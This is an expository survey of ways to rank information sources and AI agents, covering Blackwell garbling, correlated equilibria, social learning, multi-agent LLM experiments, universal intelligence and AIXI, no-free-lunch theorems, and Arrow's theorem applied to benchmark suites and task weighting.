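$$\text{val}(u) \ge \text{val}(q_1.u) = \text{val}(v.q_2) \ge \text{val}(v).$$

If player 2 has no information, the condition is ordinary garbling. Otherwise it adds a second garbling for player 2, and the two sides of the condition must match in both how accurate the players' signals are and how they are related.

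Suppose a defender replaces system C with system A, and the two sides' errors are independent given the state. The change can't hurt the defender if the attacker's information stays the same or gets worse. But if the attacker also switches from C to B, neither the old situation nor the new one is better for the defender in every game, because no garbling can turn C into B.

When the condition fails, Gensbittel and colleagues measure how much player 1 can lose by having $u$ instead of $v$. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is the smallest total difference between $q_1.u$ and $v.q_2$ over all pairs of garblings $(q_1, q_2)$. This extends the idea behind Le Cam's deficiency to two players.

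They also show that information contained only in the combination of the players' signals is worthless in zero-sum games. Suppose each player sees a random bit, and the bits match in one state and differ in the other. Neither bit alone reveals anything about the state, so either player can make both bits useless by ignoring their own, and neither player can gain. But suppose two teammates win by pressing the same button in the first state and different buttons in the second. If each presses the button that matches their own bit, they will always win, whereas without the bits they would win half of the time.

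### Equilibria in other games

Other games can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so researchers often compare information structures by the equilibria they allow. Gossner (1997), in *Comparison of information structures*, calls one information structure richer than another if, in every game, it allows every correlated equilibrium that the other allows. In a correlated equilibrium, players base their actions on signals that may be related, and no player can gain by deviating.

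Suppose two AI agents share a server, and each can send it a light or a heavy load. If both send light loads, each earns 6. If only one sends a heavy load, it earns 7 and the other earns 2. If both send heavy loads, the server crashes and both earn 0. A controller picks one of three plans with equal probability: both light, only the first heavy, or only the second heavy. It tells each agent only its own part. If the other agent obeys, an agent told to send a light load expects 4 if it obeys and 3.5 if it doesn't, and one told to send a heavy load earns 7 if it obeys and 6 if it doesn't. If both obey, each earns 5 on average.

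If both agents see the whole plan, this equilibrium disappears, because an agent that knows the other will send a light load prefers to send a heavy one. The most that both can now earn on average is about 4.67 each. Either agent could ignore the other's instruction and use only its original signal, but it would still know what the other was told. Gossner proves that one structure is richer than a second exactly when the players can "faithfully" reproduce the second structure's signals from those of the first. This adds two requirements to ordinary garbling: the players must reproduce the relation between their signals, and what they already know must not give them a reason to act differently.

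In *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) compare information structures by the outcomes they rule out, assuming that players have at least the stated information and possibly more. In the mining example, an analyst who doesn't know what the company can observe must allow for both joint mining and refusal. If the analyst learns that the company can always find the ore, the analyst can rule out joint mining.

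Their condition, individual sufficiency, requires that we can produce each player's signal in the less informative structure by adding noise to that player's own signal in the more informative one. The noise can't depend on the state or on the other players' original signals, but it may be correlated between players. Under this ranking, seeing the controller's whole plan is no more informative than seeing one part, because the plan contains nothing about the state and the definition already allows for any extra signals.

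### Rival providers of public information

*Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) compares forecasters or other "oracles" that make public announcements to players who already have private information. One oracle dominates another if, in every game, it can match each of the other's possible announcements with one that leads to the same set of equilibria. A larger set isn't enough, because the oracle can't control which equilibrium the players choose, and the extra ones may be bad.

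In the main example, two banks must each refinance today or tomorrow, and conditions will be good on only one of the days. If both know which day is good, they compete for the same investors and earn \$10 million each. If only the first bank knows, it earns \$17.5 million on average and the second earns \$4.5 million, so their total profit is higher. A public announcement can produce this result because the banks start with different private information, so one bank may be able to work out the good day from the announcement while the other can't.

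A provider may fail to dominate its rival even if, in every situation, it can add more to what the players know. Suppose everyone knows whether a company is a bank or an airline. Provider X can tell sound companies from weak ones but doesn't know which industry they are in. Provider Y can recognize only sound banks. Y can reveal which banks are sound without revealing anything about airlines, but X can't, because whatever it announces about sound and weak companies applies to both industries. Airline investors who haven't yet insured each other may prefer Y.

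Lagziel and colleagues call this kind of link an information loop. Without loops, a provider that may randomize its announcements dominates its rival exactly when it can distinguish every pair of states that the rival can, within each group of states that the players can't jointly rule out. They also solved the case with loops when there are two such groups, but not when there are more.

### Learning from other people's choices

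People can affect each other even if their payoffs don't depend on what others do. *Value of Information in Social Learning* (Sato and Shimizu, 2026) studies people who make the same decision one after another. Each person sees a private signal and all earlier choices, but not the signals behind them. One source of signals is "more socially valuable" than another if everyone does at least as well with it as with the other, in every decision problem and every equilibrium.

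This is stricter than Blackwell dominance. To put numbers on their counterexample, suppose that half the products are good, and that buying gains 0.25 if the product is good and loses 0.75 if it is bad. When a product is good, a detailed review site proves it 80% of the time and a vague one 50% of the time. When a product is bad, both sites prove it 90% of the time. Otherwise, neither site gives useful information.

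| Buyer | Average payoff, detailed site | Average payoff, vague site |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1000 | 0.0875 |
| Second | 0.1200 | 0.1213 |
| Third | 0.1240 | 0.1246 |

After an inconclusive review, the product is 67% likely to be good with the detailed site and 83% likely with the vague one. Buying is worthwhile only above 75%, so the first user of the detailed site buys only with proof that the product is good. If the first user doesn't buy, the next user can't tell whether the review was bad or inconclusive. Users of the vague site buy unless they know the product is bad, so a refusal proves to later users that it is bad. The detailed site is better for the first user and worse for everyone else.

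Sato and Shimizu prove that a source can be more socially valuable than an informative rival only if, for each state, it sometimes gives a signal that proves that state. System A from the clinic doesn't meet this requirement, so it isn't more socially valuable than C, even though it dominates C. Their sufficient condition implies that a test is more socially valuable than C if it reveals the patient's condition at least 30% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing. Apart from ties, the usual ranking still holds when there are only two signals and two actions, because each choice then reveals either the whole signal or nothing. So when the choice is to treat the patient or send them home, A is still at least as good as C for everyone in the sequence.

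### Separate agents for separate users

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested whether AI agents serve a group better when each person has their own agent or when one agent serves everyone. They ran five language models in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings, usually 20 times per scenario and arrangement. In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers needed to merge their code before a deadline. In the other two, a fully booked clinic had urgent patients, and groups made a shared order or booking.

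The table gives results for two of the models. The first two rows are percentages of the best achievable value, and the third is the percentage of urgent patients seen on time whose displaced patients also got new appointments. The separate agents could message each other.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
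| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code merging | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In shared orders and bookings, a single agent fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents. In the computing setting, separate agents that exchanged no messages achieved 7% and 2% of the best value.

The same model does worse in a team than alone, so its general ability can't explain the difference. But the single agent sees everyone's requests and tries to serve them all, while each separate agent starts with one request and one user's interests. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the kind of strategic harm in the mining example. Missing information wasn't always the problem either. In 80% of the cases where patients gave their details over several calls and Opus 5's team failed to see those patients in time, at least one agent had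 all the relevant facts by the end. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

The clinic results also show that the ranking of models can depend on whether they work alone:

| Model | Details over several calls, one agent | Details over several calls, separate agents | Details in one call, one agent | Details in one call, separate agents |
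|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 96.8% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% | 92.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 89.9% | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 88.7% | 85.2% |

When patients gave their details over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol was the best single agent but came third in teams, behind Opus 5 and Qwen. When patients gave everything in one call, GPT-5.6-sol was best both alone and in teams. A ranking of single agents therefore doesn't always predict how they will do in teams.

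These team results also depend on the instructions. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on facts they heard from other callers and finish booking before ending the call. With these instructions, the success rate of Opus 5's team rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that its single agent achieved without them. Removing the message channel also helped Opus 5's team in the clinic, where the agents could still share patient notes. In the runs that allow a direct comparison, its success rate was 81.0% without messages and 69.5% with them.

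*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) provides a cleaner test of what evaluating single agents can miss. Each agent in a group of nine chose which resource to use, and the group could complete up to eight jobs. With the model Sol, groups completed an average of 6.00 jobs when their prompts contained no number, 5.12 when all nine agents saw the same number, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. The last two conditions used the same prompts, distributed differently among the groups, and the agents chose the main resource almost equally often in both (160 and 158 times out of 216). Testing the agents one at a time on these prompts would not have revealed the difference in completed jobs.

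## Comparing agents over all computable environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter study agents that act, observe and receive rewards over time. One example is a game in which a player repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess 1, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a player who keeps count may learn to do better.

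A policy is a rule for choosing an action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history, and it is computable if a program can calculate these probabilities. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, written $V_\mu^\pi$, is its expected total reward. This value lies between 0 and 1 because either later rewards count for less or the environment limits the total reward.

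### Two policies at a fork

If two policies behave differently in some environment, there is a first point at which, after the same history, one goes left, say, and the other goes right. We can construct an environment that reproduces this history, then gives the highest reward forever to an agent that went left and nothing to an agent that went right. A second environment can do the opposite. Both policies receive the same rewards up to that point, so each does better than the other in one of these environments, and neither dominates.

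The same argument works for policies that act at random, using one action that the first policy takes more often than the second and another that it takes less often.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses such fork environments to prove that every policy is undominated, or "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other policy is at least as good in every environment and better in at least one. The theorem covers a slightly larger class than the computable environments, and Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves it for the computable ones alone. The fork environments only have to store one finite history and one action, so they are computable even if the policies are not.

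An agent that presses the same button forever is therefore undominated. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter had earlier proved that his idealized agent AIXI is undominated. He regarded this as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, and it is, but every other agent meets it too.

### Why Blackwell's theorem still holds

This result is consistent with system B from the clinic being at least as good as system C in every decision problem. Blackwell's theorem assumes that the user chooses a policy after seeing the payoffs, whereas here the policy is fixed in advance and then applied to problems without a description of them.

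An agent at the fork is in the same position as the hospital staff who had to treat after every alarm and only then, and who could do better with C than with B. If a sign always correctly showed which way led to reward, an agent that could read it would do well in both environments. But the class of all computable environments also includes some where the sign is wrong.

### No-free-lunch theorems

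Averaging over environments gives each agent a single score, but if the environments have equal weights, all agents can get the same score. For example, a farmer can drill for water at three places in a row, one with a high yield, one with a medium yield and one with a low yield. If all six arrangements are equally likely, the farmer needs two holes on average to hit the best place, whatever the drilling order and even if earlier results guide the choice of the next place. If the lowest yield is never in the middle and the four remaining arrangements are equally likely, a farmer who starts in the middle needs 1.75 holes on average, and one who tries both ends first needs 2.25.

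Wolpert and Macready proved the general result in 1997. Every search method that never tries an option twice performs the same when we average equally over all functions from a finite set of options to a finite set of values. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) point out in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that a method that climbs towards higher values then finds the highest no sooner, on average, than one that descends. These methods tie on every measure of performance exactly when functions with the same values in a different arrangement are equally likely. Our farmer's six arrangements meet this condition, but the remaining four don't.

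Assigning equal weights means assuming that the past is no guide to the future. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. Under a uniform assumption, it is just as likely to be green tomorrow. Nearly all of the weight goes to cases without a pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives a bound showing that fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length have a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string.

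Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a similar result for agents that act over time. He considered finite environments that never return to the same state, and gave equal weight to all environments of the same size. Each action therefore leads to a new state, and for every environment that gives one reward there, another is identical except that it gives a different reward. As a result, every agent gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards.

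The fork argument shows only that each of two policies beats the other in some environment. The no-free-lunch theorems show that these wins and losses cancel under equal weights, though they may not under other weights.

### Universal intelligence

There are infinitely many computable environments, so we can't give them all the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. Their measure of an agent's universal intelligence is

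$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi,$$

where $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen "reference machine". Each extra bit halves the weight.

They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will sometimes lose. In one example, a questioner points to \$10 notes one at a time and hands over each note if the player says "yes", but in the 13th round he shoots the player for saying "yes". A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "no" and survive. But a rule with such an exception generally takes a longer program, so it counts for less in the total.

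By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions led to reward after each observation scores higher because it can exploit basic regularities in many environments. Legg and Hutter point out that the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply here, because the measure doesn't weight all environments equally.

Simplicity doesn't always help much, though. Everitt and colleagues proved that some methods do better than others on search problems weighted in this way. But under weak assumptions, no computable method finds the best option much faster than random search.

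No program can calculate $K$ exactly, so the measure is a definition rather than a test anyone could run. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as unsuitable for directly evaluating real agents.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Switching machines changes the complexity of every environment by at most a fixed number of bits. The change matters little for very long descriptions, but a 10-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000.

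Hibbard showed that the choice of machine can make a single environment dominate the score. For any environment, one can design a machine that runs it when given the one-bit program "1" and requires every other program to start with at least ten zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have less than 0.001. An agent that gets the full reward in the chosen environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.5, while one that gets nothing there and the full reward everywhere else scores less than 0.001.

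Together with the fork argument, this means that for any two policies that behave differently, either can rank higher, depending on the choice of machine. To rank the first policy higher, we choose a machine that gives half of the weight to the environment where that policy wins and makes the other weights too small to reverse the result. A second machine does the same for the second policy.

Leike and Hutter applied this kind of reasoning to AIXI, which uses the weights as its prior and maximizes expected reward. AIXI therefore gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same machine as its prior. With a different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum. For any computable policy, even "do nothing", some machine gives it a score close to the maximum. For agents with a fixed lifetime, some machine gives every policy the same score.

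AIXI can't always correct a bad prior by learning. Suppose its prior gives a high probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. AIXI will follow that policy as long as the reward it expects from doing so stays above some small threshold. Because it never deviates, it never learns whether deviating would really end its rewards. If the policy predicts only one bit in three correctly, AIXI does too, which is worse than random guessing.

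We could require a "natural" machine, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to define one. One proposal requires a short program for translating to and from a standard machine, but someone still has to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter also discuss agents that explore enough for their average performance to approach the best possible, whatever the machine. Such agents may have to try actions that they expect to be disastrous. They can also approach the best possible performance by falling into a trap, because the best possible performance inside the trap is poor too.

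### Environments as voters

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) compares agents without numerical weights by treating environments as voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, whatever the margin.

Simple majorities can go round in a circle:

| Environment | Most reward | Second | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

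X beats Y by two votes to one, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with finitely many voters, a method must copy a single voter's ranking if it always gives a consistent ranking, respects unanimous votes, and compares two options using only the votes on those two. When the voters are environments, this means judging agents by one environment. Alexander shows that this is a poor test. His agents and environments don't act at random, so for any agent, there is another that earns the same reward in that environment by replaying the same actions and ignoring everything it observes.

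With infinitely many environments, other methods exist. Each one specifies which sets of environments are large enough to win an election. For every set, either it or its complement wins, but not both. Any set that contains a winning set also wins, and so does the overlap of two winning sets. The last rule prevents circles, because if X beats Y on one winning set and Y beats Z on another, X beats Z on their overlap. (Mathematicians call such a collection of sets an ultrafilter.)

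Each of these methods ranks or ties every pair of agents, but they rank some agents differently. Each fork environment has infinitely many versions, with larger or smaller rewards, so the first group can be a winning set under one method and the second group under another. Nobody can use these methods in practice, because logicians have proved that it is impossible to give an explicit example of one that doesn't just copy the comparison from a single environment.

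They also give little weight to versatility. Suppose an agent copies agent X in environments whose first observation is an even number and agent Y in the rest. This agent always ties with X or with Y, even if X and Y each perform extremely well in the environments where they are copied and terribly in the others.

### At least human level on every task

If advanced AI is defined as being "at least as good as a human on every task", then over all computable environments an AI can meet the definition only by imitating that human. Suppose the human is Alice. Her behaviour is also a policy, so if the AI ever acts differently from her, some environment rewards what she did and punishes what the AI did. The AI would therefore have to copy even her mistakes, and it couldn't then do as well everywhere as another human, Bob, who makes different mistakes.

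Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a more reasonable requirement, which counts only problems that people can provably solve. They study systems that may answer a question or abstain, and define three properties:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct.
- A group of people trust it if they assume that it is accurate.
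- It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The third requirement is weak, since even a system that guesses at random would meet it on yes-or-no questions. But Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system that is both accurate and trusted can meet it.

The proof adapts the arguments of Gödel and Turing about the limits of proof and computation. Let A be an AI system that checks whether programs eventually stop, and write a program G that asks A about G itself. If A answers that G stops, G runs forever. Otherwise G stops at once. An accurate A can't answer that G stops, because the answer would be false. So G does stop, and anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove it in a few lines, but A can never give this answer. (This version assumes that A always finishes and doesn't act at random. The full proof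 drops both assumptions by having the program inspect a record of A's work.)

The problem remains under time limits and looser accuracy standards. For any number of steps $T$, some program doesn't stop within $T$ steps, and a person who trusts A can prove this briefly, but A needs almost $T$ steps to establish it. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that always finishes and only has to give probabilities within 0.25 of the true ones. Some program stops with a probability of at least 99%, but the system always abstains on it.

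People have the same difficulty with the question "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If Alice stays silent, the correct answer is "no", and anyone but Alice can give it. Similarly, a second AI system that assumed A was accurate could solve the problem about G, but it would fail on a program written about itself. The theorem therefore doesn't show that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that it does. It rules out a system that matches people on every problem, but a system could fail on these problems and still outperform people on almost everything else.

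### Does "general intelligence" mean anything?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI) are undefined until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score performance and what resources the agent may use. The term "human-level" doesn't specify these, because people differ in their abilities, education and tools. "Able to solve any task" doesn't either. Taken literally, it includes problems that no program can solve. Otherwise, its meaning depends entirely on which tasks are chosen.

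Majumdar then defines AGI by nine conditions, one of which is succeeding on a large enough share of tasks. Whether an agent meets all nine can depend on how the tasks are weighted, because it would meet the success condition if all the weight were on a task it does well, and fail it if all the weight were on a task it does badly.

Majumdar also writes that arbitrarily small changes in the mix can make an agent fail the conditions, but the proof requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. An agent well above the required success rate can therefore still pass after a small change. Suppose an agent has to succeed on 95% of tasks and now succeeds on all those it meets. If 4% of its tasks change to ones it can't do, it still passes. If it already fails on 4%, a change of just over 1% can make it fail.

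Majumdar also proves that no program can decide, for every agent, whether it meets the conditions. He concludes that an AI can't rely on such a check to improve itself. But the proof uses a theorem about programs with no time limit. If there are finitely many tasks, and agents must finish each one within a fixed time limit, a checker could in principle run any agent on all of them. Even without these limits, a program might still be able to certify that some agents meet the conditions.

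### Limiting the environments

These impossibility results depend on a very wide range of environments, and most practical claims concern a much narrower one. In the coin game, suppose both coins have the same chance of landing heads, somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3. Then no outcome is more likely than one head, so no policy, even one that keeps careful count, beats "always guess 1" in any environment in this family. This stops being true if we add a pair of coins that always land heads, because guessing 2 is better for that pair.

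Igel and Toussaint reach a similar conclusion about search in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. When all functions in a set are weighted equally, search algorithms tie on average only if the set includes every rearrangement of each function's values. Such sets are a negligible share of all possible sets, and the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form one.

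Some limited classes of environments also make learning safer. Leike and Hutter note that bad priors do no lasting harm in environments where the agent can always get back to any earlier situation and cares enough about the distant future. An agent that makes a wrong choice there can go back and try another.

In a narrow range of environments, built-in knowledge can be more useful than generality. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no particular knowledge of Earth. Google's self-driving system would be a better driver, though AIXI would beat it in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

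This reply is weaker when an agent faces opponents. An attacker who can study an AI system may try to create situations that make its particular policy fail, and a fork environment looks contrived because it seems designed to do the same. A claim that the system defends a network better than people do therefore has to cover attacks that someone designs after seeing how the system behaves, as well as those in past records.

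## Benchmark suites and the weights put on tasks

Most published comparisons of AI models use a benchmark suite, which is a fixed list of tasks with a score for each. We can write a model's scores as a vector and say that one model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every task. This can easily happen because a suite covers only a tiny part of the range of computable environments.

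A model that dominates another is also at least as good on every weighted average of the tasks, as long as no weight is negative. The converse holds too, because a model that is behind on one task is behind overall if that task gets all the weight. If neither model dominates, we can't rank them without choosing weights or at least ruling some out.

A model that no other model dominates may still not come first under any weighting of the tasks. Suppose X scores 90 on one task and 10 on another, Y scores 10 and 90, and Z scores 40 on both. Neither X nor Y dominates Z, but under any weighting either X or Y averages at least 50, so Z never comes first.

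### How often one model wins every task

Suppose two models are evenly matched on each of 10 tasks, never tie, and have independent results on different tasks. The chance that either of them wins all 10 is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{512}.$$

Real results aren't independent, because a model that is good at one task is usually good at others. Let the first model's lead on task $k$ be $G + E_k$, where $G$ is its lead in general ability and $E_k$ is specific to the task. Suppose $G$ and the ten $E_k$ are independent draws from the same bell curve centered on zero. The first model wins all ten tasks if $G$ is larger than all of $-E_1, \dots, -E_{10}$. These 11 numbers are independent and have the same distribution, so $G$ is the largest with probability 1/11. The second model has the same chance of winning all ten, so the probability that one model wins every task is 2/11,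 or about 18%. With 100 tasks it is still about 2%, but it would be practically zero if results were independent.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measured how far real benchmarks overlap. They used the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has scores for 4,576 language models on six benchmarks. All 15 pairs of benchmarks were positively correlated. The correlation was 0.96 between BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects. To summarize the overlap, Sha and Zhao split the variation in scores into independent components and calculated the "effective dimensionality",

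$$\frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share of the variation along component $i$. This would be 6 if the six benchmarks varied independently and equally, and 1 if they all moved together. It was 1.7.

### Changing the weights

Even with this much overlap, the top place depends on the weights. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random weightings of the six benchmarks and compared the winner with the model that leads under equal weights. When all combinations of weights were equally likely, a different model came first in 38% of trials, and 23 models came first at least once. They also tried other spreads of weights:

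| Weights | Share of trials with a different leader |
|---|---|
| Close to equal | 12% |
| Moderately unequal | 19% |
| All combinations equally likely | 38% |
| Very unequal | 63% |

The model that leads under equal weights ranks only 441st on MATH, the mathematics benchmark. Removing MMLU-Pro, which by one measure adds almost nothing to the other five benchmarks, drops that model to fourth. Nine of the top ten models stay in the top ten, so the suite is much more reliable for identifying a group of strong models than for identifying the best one. The strongest models also differ from each other in more ways than the models just below them do, with scores that have an effective dimensionality of about 2.7 compared with 1.6. These are open models well behind the current best, so the figures may not carry over to newer ones.

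Other suites have much steadier rankings, at least when the tests are repeated. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 tasks from the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Over three runs, each model's score had a standard deviation of only 1 to 2 percentage points, and the ranking was the same every time. This shows that luck had little effect on the ranking, but not whether different task weights would change it.

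The ranking did change between the six categories of grading criteria. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score and led on following instructions, internal consistency and transparency. Claude Opus 4.6 led on client readiness and on risk and compliance, so a bank that cared mainly about those would prefer it. Dominance across individual tasks was also rare, even between models of very different strength. GPT-5.2 beat Grok 4 on 98% of the tasks but lost on about two.

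### Weights taken from people's jobs

An employer can narrow down the task weights by asking what its work requires. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) built "suitability profiles" for this purpose in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*.

They first had two language models rate how much each of about 19,500 test questions demands of capabilities such as planning, language and memory. They dropped two capabilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the other 16 into eight groups. From the questions that an AI system got right and wrong, they then estimated its level on each of the eight. Finally, 410 employees chose the five most important activities in their jobs and, for each one, divided 100 points among the five capabilities it most relied on. If $c_k$ is a system's level on capability $k$ and $w_{tk}$ is the weight of that capability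 in activity $t$, the system's suitability is

$$\log S_t = \sum_k w_{tk}\,c_k.$$

Among six systems from Google and OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities. Its estimated profile doesn't dominate the others, because Gemini 3 Flash has a slightly higher level on information integration and control (5.06 against 4.90, a difference well within the uncertainty). But Gemini 3.1 Pro is far ahead on planning actions (4.25 against 2.37). If these were the only two capabilities that counted, Gemini 3 Flash would rank higher only if information integration and control had more than 92% of the weight. No activity had weights that uneven, because the employees gave substantial weight to planning, memory and language in almost all of them.

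The formula is linear in the weights, so a system that ranks first for each of the 18 activities also ranks first for any job that mixes them. An evaluator can therefore rank models over a range of weights by checking only the extreme cases. Prunty and colleagues also varied how far strength in one capability could make up for weakness in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first at every setting for 17 activities, and lost first place in administrative work only at the most extreme setting.

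The profiles show which system suits an activity better, but not whether that system can do it. The employees judged how important each capability was, not how much of it the work needs. They also judged what a person needs, and an AI system may do the same work differently. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning and AI systems may rely more on patterns they have seen before. The test questions were mostly text, and the systems had none of the extra tools that companies often add.

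### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

Instead of choosing numerical weights, we could let each measure of performance vote for the model it ranks higher. As we saw with environments as voters, majority votes can go round in a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found such circles in HELM MMLU, a suite of exam questions in 57 subjects. These are the results for three models on formal logic, where shorter times and outputs count as better:

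| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues tried different sets of three measures and found cycles like this one in 51 of the 57 subjects.

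Averaging each model's ranks avoids circular rankings, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others. On world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 ranked fifth. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth and GPT-3.5 rose to fourth. Llama 2 was the least accurate model, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. The researchers found similar reversals in 44 subjects.

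Arrow's theorem applies to measures as it does to a finite set of environments, so no method of combining rankings can avoid every such problem. With at least three models, a rule that works for every possible combination of rankings must either always copy a single measure's ranking or sometimes produce a circular ranking, contradict an order shared by every measure, or let the order of two models depend on how other models are ranked.

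The theorem is about rules that use only rankings. A weighted average of scores also uses the size of each lead, which lets it avoid both circles and reversals. But someone has to decide how many seconds are worth a percentage point of accuracy. Some suites avoid that decision by giving the best model on each measure 100 and the worst 0. Adding a very slow model then shrinks the differences between the other models' speed scores, which can reverse their overall order.

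Gordienko and colleagues avoid the theorem by no longer requiring a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, since real measures don't produce them all. One pattern that works is "single-peaked" rankings, where the models can be put in an order, perhaps from small to large, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Majority votes then can't form a cycle. With three models, the pattern requires that the middle one never come last. On formal logic, each of the three models comes last on some measure, so no order works.

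Of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested, 1,426 (41%) had single-peaked rankings in every subject. An evaluator would have to check again whenever a new model appeared, because the new model could break the pattern. Majority voting also counts each measure equally and ignores the size of a lead, so being a hundredth of a second faster can cancel out being twice as accurate.

### Diversity and stability

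According to Gordienko and colleagues, Zhang and Hardt used Arrow's theorem in 2024 to highlight a trade-off between the diversity of a suite and the stability of its rankings. If model X ranks above model Y on every task, X keeps the better average rank whatever other models we add, but any one of the tasks would be enough to rank the pair. A diverse suite, whose tasks often rank models differently, provides more information about the models, but its overall ranking depends more on the task weights and on which other models are included.

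Sha and Zhao put a number on one side of this trade-off. If two benchmarks have a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation between a weighted average of the two and whichever one it reflects less well is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

For BBH and MMLU-Pro this limit is 0.99, so their average is a good substitute for either. But among 188 well-known models, MATH had a correlation of −0.64 with MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. The limit for that pair is only 0.42, so someone who needs a model for mathematics would learn little from their average. Among all 4,576 models, the same correlation was about +0.5, largely because the mix of model sizes was different. Whether a suite counts as diverse therefore depends on which models we compare.

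### One number for general ability

General indices combine many benchmarks into one scale. A well-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, use a similar method. They give each model an ability $\theta$ and each benchmark a difficulty $b$ and a steepness $a$, and choose these numbers so that the expected scores

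$$\Phi\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

are as close as possible to the actual ones, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose two models have abilities of 0 and 1, and the steepness is 1. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of −2, their expected scores are 98% and 99.9%. On a hard one with a difficulty of 1, they are 16% and 50%. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 2 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 34 on the hard one, and the curves correct for this. They also make it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks. In Lin and Lin's collection of 148 benchmarks and 354 model versions, scores existed for only about 10% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

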